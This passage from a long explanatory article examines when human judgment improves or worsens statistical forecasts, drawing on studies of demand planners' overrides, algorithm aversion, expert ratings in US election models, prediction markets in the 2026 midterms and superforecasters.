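A formula that combined the planners' forecasts with the promotion model's was still more accurate than either alone, presumably because planners know how one promotion differs from another. It is uncertain how well this would work in practice, since planners may forecast differently once they know a formula will revise their numbers.

Outside promotion weeks, the planners' downward changes reduced the average error by about 6%. Trapero and colleagues think this is because planners know when a promotion has ended. After several weeks of high sales, the software keeps forecasting high sales for a while. Downward changes may do well partly because they correct this known fault, and past sales are a good guide to how far the forecast should fall. Planners have no such guide when they raise a forecast for a new promotion.

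### What held up in a larger test

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes and colleagues applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of the products, though this varied somewhat between datasets. This share counts a product on which planners halved the error the same as one on which they cut it by 1%, so a result near one half doesn't mean the changes had no effect. But it gives a company little reason to expect that revising a typical product's forecast will improve it.

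Again, upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, and downward changes, especially large ones, typically improved them. These findings come from reanalyses of existing data, and two of the three researchers also worked on the original British study, but the evidence now covers far more than four companies.

Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked, although access to such information is the usual justification for overrides. Planners seemed to react instead to cues that were irrelevant or carried little information. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention a large error in the previous forecast and a bias toward optimism among the reasons for adjusting.

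Other studies support this. *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2009) found that managers' changes at Organon were largely predictable from their earlier ones. A manager's own past adjustment had about three times as much influence on the next one as the model's past errors did. If managers changed forecasts only when they heard news, their changes should be much harder to predict. In an experiment reported in *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015), people adjusting forecasts for an upcoming promotion paid particular attention to the size and timing of the last promotion. They consistently underestimated the effect of promotions, so the optimism seen in companies may come partly from working in one.

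### Why did large changes do better?

In the British study, large changes tended to improve accuracy more than small ones and were more often in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues divided the changes into a larger and a smaller half. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger increases were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For decreases, the figures were 79% and 63%.

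Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners risk a large change only when they have solid information, such as a confirmed order or a big promotion. If a planner doubles a forecast and sales do not move, senior managers will want to know why. Small changes are often tweaks, or hedges by someone who has heard a rumor and only half believes it. On this account, large changes did better because of the information that prompted them, and their size did not itself improve the forecast.

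This is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. The researchers had no independent record of how reliable the planners' information was, so they used the size of each change as a stand-in. Some indirect evidence supports the idea. Changes in the same direction as the latest movement in sales reduced the median error by 6 percentage points after a rise and 12 after a fall, while changes in the opposite direction made little difference. The researchers suspect that when the directions matched, the event the planner had in mind was already affecting sales.

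If the size of a change is only a sign that the planner had important news, it should be a less reliable sign where planners make large changes for poor reasons. The other companies' data support this. Franses and Legerstee (2007) found in *What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?* that smaller changes at Organon generally led to better forecasts, although some very large ones helped. Managers there changed nearly every forecast and often raised them out of habit, so a large change was not necessarily a response to important news. In the promotion data, the largest increases were the worst changes.

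Small changes had some value too. When Fildes and colleagues tested a rule that canceled the smaller half of the manufacturers' changes, the mean error rose from 30% to 36% for forecasts that planners had lowered, and from 42.5% to 45% for those they had raised. The median error fell slightly for raised forecasts and hardly changed for lowered ones. Many of the small changes were cautious but in the right direction, and canceling them discarded that information.

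A company that took the finding about size as advice could easily make its forecasts worse. Suppose sales will be 5% above the software's forecast, and a planner correctly wants to raise the forecast by 5%. If the company accepts only changes of 15% or more, the planner may ask for 15%. The forecast would then be about 10% too high, roughly twice the error of the software's original forecast.

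## Why do people override too often, and what helps?

At the food manufacturer in the British study, planners changed 91% of the software's forecasts. They are unlikely to have had useful news about nearly every product, so many of the changes probably had other causes. Fildes and Goodwin, who interviewed the planners and sat in on their meetings, suggest several, both psychological and organizational. Some have experimental support, while others rest on those interviews and meetings.

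### Reasons for changing a forecast without real news

Sales rise and fall partly by chance, but people readily find an explanation for every swing. A planner might say that sales rose before one price increase because customers were stocking up, and didn't rise before the previous one because interest rates were making customers cautious. Such flexible explanations cannot help predict next month's sales, but they can make the planner confident in the next adjustment. Financial journalists do this too. On the day in 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture, US government bonds rose and then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News used the capture to explain both movements. Research reviewed by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* confirms that forecasters see patterns where none exist.

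The illusion of control may strengthen this habit. Effort and skill usually give people more control over a result. Adjusting a forecast also feels like skilled work, so planners may believe they can predict movements that are random. Fildes and Goodwin took this plausible explanation from psychology and did not test it on the planners.

They did see planners paying too much attention to recent data, examining the latest movements in a sales graph closely and often ignoring earlier ones. Planners at one company gave the software at most three years of data because "the trends were different" before that, though there was no sign that anyone had checked. Sometimes they gave it only six months. Software with six months of data cannot learn a yearly pattern such as a Christmas peak, so a planner has to add the peak by hand. Some useful overrides may therefore have corrected a problem that the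 company had created by limiting the data.

Fildes and Goodwin attribute many of the harmful increases to optimism, which enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. Planners may also forecast high because they fear running out of stock. In a survey of forecasters, 64% considered it more costly to forecast too low than too high.

In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) studied this second explanation with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. The experiment included targets of 85% or 98.5% for how often stock should be sufficient to meet demand. Such a target should affect how much a company stocks, but not how much it expects customers to buy. Yet people tended to forecast too high when the target was high, especially during promotions. Earlier experiments had found that stock targets influenced forecasts even when people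 were told to forecast the most likely demand and had a financial incentive to be accurate. Forecasts can therefore be too high without any pressure from sales staff.

Planners may also make changes to show that they are doing their job, which could explain why many of the changes Fildes and Goodwin saw were tiny. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early on and accept the later ones once they are tired. This is only an anecdote, and the pattern could also arise because companies discuss their most important products first. A company could test whether tiredness matters by shuffling the agenda.

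### Losing faith in a model after seeing its mistakes

People may also override a model because they no longer trust it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments on how people react to a model's mistakes. In the first, 361 people predicted how well MBA students had done from facts such as their test scores and work experience. Before the main task, one group practiced on 15 students and saw how accurate they had been, a second saw how accurate a statistical model was on 15 students, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid according to their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, and the choice applied to all ten.

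The model did better than people in every experiment. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Those who saw both the model's results and the human ones were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. In three of the four experiments that allow the comparison, even the people who saw the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen its results.

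People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. They lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors in all four of these experiments, but lost confidence in a human forecaster, whose errors were larger, in only one. Unrealistic expectations may partly explain this. In one version of the airline task, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but people actually got about two.

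These experiments help explain why people abandon a good model altogether. They are weaker evidence about planners who keep the model and add 50 cases to its forecast, because the participants could not make partial changes and had no information that the model lacked.

### Why other experiments found a preference for algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In most of their experiments, people made an estimate, received a number as advice, and could then revise their answer. Everyone in a given task received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In the main experiments both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged other people's estimates. Logg and colleagues then measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

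weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is then advised that the answer is 163, and settles on 153 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. People consistently gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

| Task | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
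|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The same task, with university participants | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Predicting songs' positions in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting how much one person would like another | 0.26 | 0.38 |

When 119 researchers tried to predict the result of the last task, they expected, on average, that people would give the algorithm less weight.

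The two sets of experiments are compatible because they tested different things. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly had people choose between a model's forecasts and their own, and the aversion appeared after people had seen the model make mistakes. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with other people, and participants didn't see the record of either. People in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had not seen the model's results also tended to prefer the model.

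Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who forecast regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Both findings apply to demand planners, who are experienced and have opinions of their own. Planners also see the software's mistakes every month.

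Even the people who favored algorithms gave their own guesses too much weight. In the photograph task, the advice was 163 pounds and the man weighed 164, so almost any departure from the advice made the estimate worse. Participants who believed an algorithm had produced the advice gave their own first guess an average weight of 0.55.

People's general attitudes to algorithms seem mixed. *In Praise of Computation*, a more recent study, found that people split about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved toward the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

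### Letting people change the model a little

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a math test, knowing that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to choose between the model's unadjusted forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model's. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose the model's.

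The size of the allowed change made little difference to how many people chose the model. In a second experiment, 47% of people chose a model they could not change. The share rose to 71% when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was five, and 68% when it was two. On average, people used only about half of the change they were allowed. In a follow-up, the option to make small changes also raised the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, about the same increase as for an algorithm.

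In a third experiment, people completed one round of forecasts, learned how accurate they had been, and chose a method for the next round. The average errors in the second round were:

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model's forecasts, changed by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model's forecasts, changed freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

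Participants chose their own method, so these groups may have differed in other ways. But participants offered the option of limited changes also did better overall than those offered unlimited changes, whichever method they chose.

Small overrides added little or nothing to the model's accuracy, since the difference between its unchanged forecasts and those with limited changes was small enough to be due to chance. Their benefit was that they made people willing to use a model they might otherwise have ignored.

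A company should be careful about copying the 10-percentile limit. The participants had no information that the model lacked, so the limit could block little except mistakes. A planner who knows that a large customer has canceled an order may need to cut the forecast by half. A tight limit would prevent most of that cut, even though changes like this are the reason to let people override forecasts at all. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters have important information of their own.

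### Merchants who overruled the software

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how overrides by experienced merchants affected profits at a car-parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended removing certain products from its stores, and merchants could overrule it and keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores and the merchants in the other 85%. It could then compare the profits from the two decisions on the same product, which ordinary company records rarely allow.

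The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing, but reduced them on mature and declining products. The gain on a growing product was roughly three times the loss on one of the others, so growing products must have been a small minority for the overall effect to be negative.

One likely reason is that past sales are a poor guide to a product whose sales are still growing. A part for a recent car model may sell slowly at first and then much faster as those cars age and need repairs. A merchant may expect this increase before it shows up in the sales data. For a mature product, the software can use a long sales record, and the merchant probably has less to add.

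This suggests that a company should allow overrides on growing products and restrict them on mature ones, but the retailer did not test that policy. The results cover only overrides that kept a product the software would have removed. In the pricing trials at Zalando, selective limits also worked better than blanket ones.

### Which remedies work?

A good remedy would prevent uninformed changes without making it hard to act on real news. Goodwin tested three simple methods in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). Participants had statistical forecasts of series that followed a regular pattern except when foreseeable special events disturbed the pattern. One method kept the statistical forecast unless the person explicitly asked to change it, and another required the person to record a reason for any change. Both led people to make better use of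 the statistical forecasts and improved accuracy. The third, asking people how much to add or subtract instead of asking for a new forecast, was less successful.

Requiring people to request a change or give a reason for it comes closest to preventing harmful changes without blocking useful ones. Either requirement adds a little work to every change, which may discourage someone from turning 600 into 610 out of habit but should not stop someone who knows about a promotion. Neither limits the size of a justified change.

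Asking people to record reasons for their changes may work less well in companies than in an experiment. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. People readily find explanations for random movements in a graph, so they can also easily give a reason for an unnecessary change. The records become more useful if someone later compares them with the outcomes. If changes marked "promotion" usually improve the forecast and changes marked "market trend" usually make it worse, the company knows which ones to question. Fildes and Goodwin also recommend reviewing large errors afterward, without assigning blame.

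Mechanical damping, which shrinks every change by a fixed proportion, works even when nobody can tell a good reason from a bad one. At Organon, averaging the managers' forecasts with the model's, which halves every change, typically improved on both. But damping also shrinks useful changes. The British manufacturers' forecasts suggest treating increases and cuts differently. The increases were typically almost twice as large as they should have been, so halving them would have made them about right. The cuts were already close to the right size, and halving them would have left those forecasts about 8% too high. Damping only the increases would have kept the full benefit of the cuts. Increases in the wrong direction would still have been wrong, but half as large.

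Showing planners what happened in similar cases could also help them choose a sensible size for an adjustment. In research with Lee and others published in 2007, Fildes and Goodwin designed software that lets a forecaster look up past promotions similar to the one being planned. If three similar promotions each raised sales by 20% to 30%, a planner who wants to add 80% has good reason to reconsider, but can still add 80% if this promotion is different.

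But more information does not always improve judgment. Fahimnia and colleagues describe one experiment in which promotional information of unclear value made forecasts less accurate. In another, forecasters often misread the information that came with promotional forecasting models and so made excessive changes. De Baets and Harvey found that giving people statistical forecasts that included the full effect of promotions nearly eliminated bias and reduced random error by 20%. When past promotions are similar enough to learn from, it is probably better to have the model estimate a new promotion's effect and tell planners clearly that the forecast includes it.

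Banning small changes is a poor remedy because it also discards cautious but correct ones, as the British manufacturers' data showed. A ban's main benefit is saving planners' time, and making the statistical forecast the default may save that time without forbidding any changes.

None of these methods deals directly with planners who forecast high to avoid running out of stock. Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to ask first for the most likely level of sales, and only then to adjust for the costs of having too much or too little stock. The experiments on stock targets suggest that instructions alone may not be enough. It may be safer to keep the target from the forecasters and have someone else decide how much stock to hold.

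## Have expert judgments improved election forecasts?

Expert ratings have made only a small difference to the best-known U.S. congressional forecast, and people who overrule the polls have a mixed record. There is also much less evidence than in demand planning, because a company forecasts thousands of products a month, while Americans elect a Congress once every two years and polling errors tend to be shared across states.

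A poll-based model starts by averaging the polls in each race. The congressional model that FiveThirtyEight founder Nate Silver describes in his newsletter, the Silver Bulletin, gives more weight to recent polls, large samples and pollsters with good records, and it corrects for firms that habitually favor one party. Many House races have few or no polls, so the model uses the national political environment and polls of similar districts to estimate what polls there would show. It then adds "fundamentals", such as how the district usually votes, whether the incumbent is running and how much money each candidate has raised.

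Finally, the model simulates the election 40,000 times, adding random errors to the forecasts each time. Some errors affect every race in the country, some affect only similar states, and some affect a single race. If Democrats win the Senate in 26,000 of the simulations, the model gives them a 65% chance.

Judgment enters an election forecast when the modeler chooses the assumptions, when the model uses experts' ratings of individual races as an extra input, or when someone looks at the result and decides it is wrong.

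### The same polls can produce very different odds

In one of Silver's examples, a candidate who leads by three points has an 88% chance of winning if the forecast's margin of error is five points, but a 72% chance if it is ten. The modeler has to decide which margin is right. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) reports that just before the November 2026 midterms, Silver's model gave Democrats an 82% chance of winning the Senate, while The Economist's gave them about 50%. Both models relied heavily on public polls.

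Forecasts of the 2018 House elections varied widely too. *Consistency of Forecasts for the U.S. House of Representatives* (2018) reports that academic models predicted Democratic gains of 27 to 44 seats. FiveThirtyEight's final forecast of a 39-seat gain was almost exactly right.

These choices are judgments, but they are closer to improving a model than to a planner's overrides, because they apply to every race at once and the modeler can test them on past elections. Before 2026, for example, Silver asked whether the model should rely more on fundamentals now that fewer people split their votes between parties. Past results suggested that it should, so he gave them more weight.

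### What did expert ratings add?

In 2018 FiveThirtyEight began publishing its congressional forecast in three versions. Lite uses mainly polls, Classic adds fundamentals, and Deluxe adds race ratings from the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball. Experts at these outlets put each race in a category such as "toss-up" or "lean Democratic". Classic therefore serves as the base forecast, and the expert ratings added in Deluxe serve as the override.

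Experts' election ratings have been surprisingly accurate since the 1960s, the political scientist Michael Franz reports in Grossmann (2026), *How well can we predict elections?* An independent statistician judged Crystal Ball the most accurate forecaster of the 2018 House elections, according to Newman (2018), *‘Sabato’s Crystal Ball’ Tops List of Best Forecasters for 2018 Midterm Elections*, an article from the university that houses Crystal Ball.

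But Silver finds that the raters share a persistent bias. They are good at telling which races are stronger for each party, yet until late in the campaign they tend to assume the country is evenly divided. In August 2026 their ratings implied a national Democratic lead of about two points, while Classic's estimate was about seven.

Deluxe corrects for this before it uses the ratings. Suppose Classic has a Democrat ahead by one point, and the ratings imply she is behind by two. Deluxe first shifts the ratings five points toward the Democrats, to match its own estimate of the national political environment, so they put her ahead by three. It then blends them with Classic, typically giving the ratings about one-sixth of the weight in congressional races with polling, which puts her ahead by 1.3 points. Without the correction, her lead would shrink to half a point, and the race would be tied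 if the ratings also had the one-third weight they received in earlier years.

It makes sense to use experts for their knowledge of individual races. Someone who follows a race closely may know about a weak candidate or a local quarrel that the fundamentals don't capture. In election forecasting, this knowledge is the closest thing to a broken-leg cue. But that person has no special insight into the national mood, which polls measure better.

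The measured benefit is nevertheless tiny. Silver reports that in recent elections Deluxe has typically called only one or two more races correctly than Classic out of about 500, an improvement of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Counting correct calls is a crude test because most of the races are not close, and a winner given a 55% chance counts the same as one given a 95% chance. Average Brier scores would be more informative, and anyone can calculate them for 2018 from the fivethirtyeight R package, which contains the results and all 1,518 forecasts from the three versions.

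A rougher way to compare the three versions is by the odds they gave Democrats of winning a whole chamber. The blog Down With Tyranny (2018) recorded these odds in September 2018, and Angry Bear's *Election Forecasting* recorded another set during the 2020 or 2022 campaign. Democrats won control in every case, so higher odds were more accurate. The table gives Brier scores in parentheses.

| Chance of Democratic control | Lite | Classic | Deluxe |
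|---|---|---|---|
| House, September 2018 | 70% (0.09) | 80% (0.04) | 75% (0.06) |
| Senate, 2020 or 2022 campaign | 70% (0.09) | 67% (0.11) | 62% (0.14) |

Adding fundamentals improved the forecast in the first case and hurt it in the second, while adding expert judgments moved it away from the outcome both times. Campbell, who has written a history of polling failures, points out that the final Deluxe forecast of 2022 gave Republicans a 59% chance of winning the Senate. They did not win it, so the forecast's Brier score on that question was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 a coin toss would have scored.

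A faulty correction may have been part of the problem. When Silver audited the code in 2026, he found that Deluxe had not fully removed the raters' assumption of an evenly divided country. In a strong Democratic year such as 2018, that error would have lowered the Democrats' odds. But these few snapshots from a few campaigns cannot establish that the ratings did harm.

A good fit to past elections doesn't show that the expert ratings helped either. Angry Bear notes that Deluxe contains everything in Classic plus the ratings, so it can always be made to fit old results at least as well, even if it predicts new ones worse. The weight Silver now gives the ratings, one-sixth, is perhaps the best summary of their value. If that weight is about right, then by the rule for blending two forecasts, an equal mix of Classic and the experts would do worse than Classic alone.

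### People who overruled the polls

Before the 2022 midterms, many commentators predicted a "red wave" of Republican victories that the polls did not show. RealClearPolitics projected that Republicans would hold 53 Senate seats, but they ended up with 49. Morris (2022), in *The (good) pollsters got the midterms right*, notes that his team at The Economist had expected a small Republican win in the House and a toss-up in the Senate. Silver, quoted in Political Wire's *How the Midterm Forecasts Performed* (2023), later called the polls among the most accurate in recent history and said the talk of a red wave arose largely in spite of them.

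Silver had made a similar mistake himself. In August 2015 he put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. He raised it to 5% in September, 6% in November and 12% to 13% in early January, according to his own list in Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016). Silver didn't use a statistical model for any of these estimates, and he later thought this "may have been most of the problem."

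Trump was leading the polls, but Nate Silver discounted that lead, chiefly because earlier outsiders had faded. He had no private information. Sam Wang, a rival forecaster, argues in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016) that clear signs had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver went beyond the data.

Silver, quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), said a more rigorous approach might have given Trump a 10% or 15% chance of winning the nomination, instead of 2%. Those odds would still have looked bad once he won. A 12% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.77 and a 2% forecast gets 0.96, where lower is better. But if the true chance was 12%, forecasting 2% adds only 0.01 to the score on average. The better argument against the 2% forecast is that a handful of past nominations could not justify so much confidence.

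A French trader known as Théo did have new information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported before the election that he had bet about $30 million on Trump through the prediction market Polymarket, and had told an interviewer that his only aim was to make money. Théo believed that ordinary polls underestimated Trump's support. According to The Block, he had noticed that Trump did better when pollsters asked people whom their neighbors would vote for, so he commissioned his own poll. The reasoning is that people who won't admit to supporting a candidate may still say that their neighbors do.

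YouGov ran the poll in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and added North Carolina. In an email included in an account republished by Grey Swan Fraternity, Théo said that the results matched Polymarket's prices, which implied a 55% to 60% chance of Trump winning each of the first three states, while ordinary polls showed ties. Trump won all four states, and Théo's accounts made nearly $79 million by one estimate.

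Théo's bet successfully overrode the polls, using evidence they lacked. It is less clear that his own poll changed the forecast implied by market prices, since it agreed with them, and his purchases may have helped to raise them. He did conclude that Kamala Harris was very unlikely to win all three of the northern states that formed her most likely path to victory. If Trump had a 60% chance in each and the results were independent, her chance of winning all three would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If the three states always voted together, it would be 40%. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and Théo's win is not enough to determine it.

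### Do markets beat polls that someone has adjusted?

Supporters of prediction markets often cite the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet small sums on presidential elections. From 1988 to 2004, the market was closer to the final result than a poll from the same time in 74% of 964 comparisons. The polls covered only five elections, so this is weaker evidence than 964 independent comparisons would be.

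In *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, Erikson and Wlezien (2008) argue that comparing market prices with raw polls is unfair, because a poll records how people would vote today, while a market price is a forecast of Election Day. Early leads tend to shrink, so a ten-point lead in June is not a forecast of a ten-point win. They used elections going back to 1952 to estimate how much leads usually shrink, and adjusted the polls to match. According to Midas Oracle's *Polls over prediction markets?*, the market beat the raw polls, but the adjusted polls beat the market.

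Market prices also have biases, and correcting them can make markets more accurate than polls. Much of the dispute is therefore about which numbers to adjust before comparing them. In the 2008 campaign, FiveThirtyEight's adjusted polls were slightly more accurate than raw prices on Intrade, a large prediction market at the time. Once the prices were adjusted too, they were more accurate than the polls, especially early in the campaign and in close races.

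Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, compared betting on presidential elections before and after scientific polling began, and found that prices predicted results far better in the earlier period. One possible reason is that traders once had to gather information for themselves and can now copy the polls.

Traders may still notice when polls deserve less trust. arpitrage's *How Prediction Markets Beat Polls* compared state forecasts for 2020 and found that states where FiveThirtyEight gave Democrats about a 74% chance were really toss-ups. Market odds were much more accurate, and they were somewhat more skeptical of Democratic leads in states where the polls had missed in 2016. The states are not independent evidence of traders' skill, though, because the polls overstated Democratic support across much of the country that year. Anyone who leaned toward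 Republicans for any reason would have done well in many states at once.

### Combining methods

PollyVote, a forecasting project that began in 2004, averages forecasts from polls, markets and experts. It first averages the forecasts within each method, so that all the polls become one number, and then averages across the methods. *Combining forecasts for U.S. presidential elections* (Graefe, Cuzán and colleagues, 2009) tested this on the five elections from 1992 to 2008. Averaging within methods reduced the error by 17% to 40%, and averaging across them reduced it further.

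Over six elections up to 2012, the combined forecast, PollyVote, had less than half the error of a typical poll, model or expert judgment. Some of that gain is guaranteed, because the error of an average can't exceed the average error of the forecasts in it. Prediction markets, the most accurate single method, are a harder test, and PollyVote's error was 16% lower than theirs. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2014) report that it was also more accurate than FiveThirtyEight in 2012, with the largest advantage early in the year, when the outcome was most uncertain.

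These results favor blending. They concern forecasts of vote share, which contain more information than a record of who won. However, experts were only one of several inputs, and PollyVote did not survey them before 2004, so its success is weak evidence about how much they contributed. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024) still includes people's expectations of who will win, alongside polls, models and naive forecasts.

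### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026. Morris, who runs the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, compared its final odds with those of its rivals.

| Forecaster | Democratic House | Brier score | Democratic Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (model) | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
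| Polymarket (market) | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi (market) | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

Since both events happened, each column ranks the forecasters by how confident they were. Morris says his model's odds for each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from August 1, but all those daily comparisons depend on the same two outcomes.

A single polling error could have reversed the Senate ranking. Before the vote, Morris estimated that Democrats would win 54 seats if the polls missed as they had in 2018 and 2022, but only 50, one short of a majority, if they missed as in recent presidential years (Political Wire, *The Final Forecasts*, 2026). In the second case, The Economist's coin-toss forecast would have scored much better than Silver's 82%. Markets and models both drew on polls, directly or indirectly (Fisher, *US midterms 2026*, 2026), so markets offered little protection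 against such an error.

Individual races provide somewhat more evidence. According to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), the New York Times found that the markets did no better than the forecasting models for most of the campaign, but did better as Election Day approached and the polls became stale. Morris, whose model the Times ranked first over the whole campaign, accepts in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026) that markets beat it on individual races in the final days. One would expect traders to help at that stage, since they can react to news that arrives after the last poll.

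*Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) is more favorable to the markets, reporting that they largely outperformed late polls at picking the winners of several key races. This does not conflict with the Times finding, because the Times compared markets with models rather than polls. Markets had also performed poorly elsewhere that year. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), listed surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

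The expert raters again treated the year as more neutral than it was. In September, all three versions of Silver's model gave Democrats a 63% to 69% chance of winning the Senate, and markets gave them 61%. The Cook Political Report still listed seven races as toss-ups, including New Hampshire, where models and markets heavily favored the Democrat. Silver called this caution increasingly hard to justify (quoted in Goddard 2026, *Expert Ratings Are Ignoring Signs of a Blue Wave*). The ratings moved toward the Democrats late in the campaign (Morris and Marriner 2026, *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*). Over the whole campaign, FiftyPlusOne's model predicted control of both chambers better than the ratings did.

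Superforecasters, people who have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, beat Polymarket on 16 Senate races in 2026. Their forecasts from the day before the election had an average Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better). Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, published these figures in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) while Alaska was still counting votes. The figures assume that the Democrat wins there, but the superforecasters stay ahead either way.

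The superforecasters' entire lead over Polymarket came from five races, in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina. They gave the Democrat better odds than Polymarket did in each race, and the Democrat won all five. Iowa alone, where they gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket's odds were 43%, accounts for about 40% of the lead. The superforecasters may have understood each state better than the traders did, or they may have made one correct judgment, that Democrats would have a good night, which improved all five forecasts.

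There is even less evidence on AI forecasters. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) had ten chatbots read the polls, the betting markets and his own model two weeks before the election, then name the winners. All ten correctly predicted that Democrats would take both chambers. However, he asked for one answer without hedging, so there are no probabilities to score, and the ten answers were far from independent because the chatbots read the same few websites. When Wheeler had them answer without that material, six of the ten predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate.

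## How do superforecasters depart from base rates and crowds?

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and move away from it in small steps as evidence arrives. Most of what researchers know about this practice comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would cease to be Italy's prime minister before January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won.

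The project began its first season with more than 2,000 volunteers. It paid them the same regardless of accuracy, but it showed them their Brier scores and listed the best forecasters on leaderboards. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and people could change their answers at any time. Each day's score used a person's latest answer, so an outdated forecast kept hurting their score. The tournament was also a large experiment that randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and teamwork. After each season, the project named the top 2% superforecasters and put them on teams together.

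### Starting from a base rate

In September 2011, forecasters in a geopolitical tournament estimated the probability that a confrontation involving government forces would turn deadly in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

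Some of that decline occurs simply because less time is left. If a clash is equally likely at any time and the chance over four months is 20%, the chance falls to about 11% with two months left and 4% with 20 days left. Someone who still says 20% in mid-December has in effect overridden the base rate by leaving their forecast unchanged.

On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone. (The tournament added the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the usual score, so always answering 50% earns 0.5.) A constant forecast of 15% would have scored about 1.44, and one of 19% about 1.31. The teams' lower forecasts may still have been better, since events with a 15% chance sometimes happen.

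### What did training, teams and selection add?

The most effective training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to look for a reference class (a set of similar past events) and to average the estimates of models, polls and experts. It also warned them against overconfidence and neglecting base rates. The table groups average Brier scores from the second season by when people made their forecasts, using the tournament's doubled scale.

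| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

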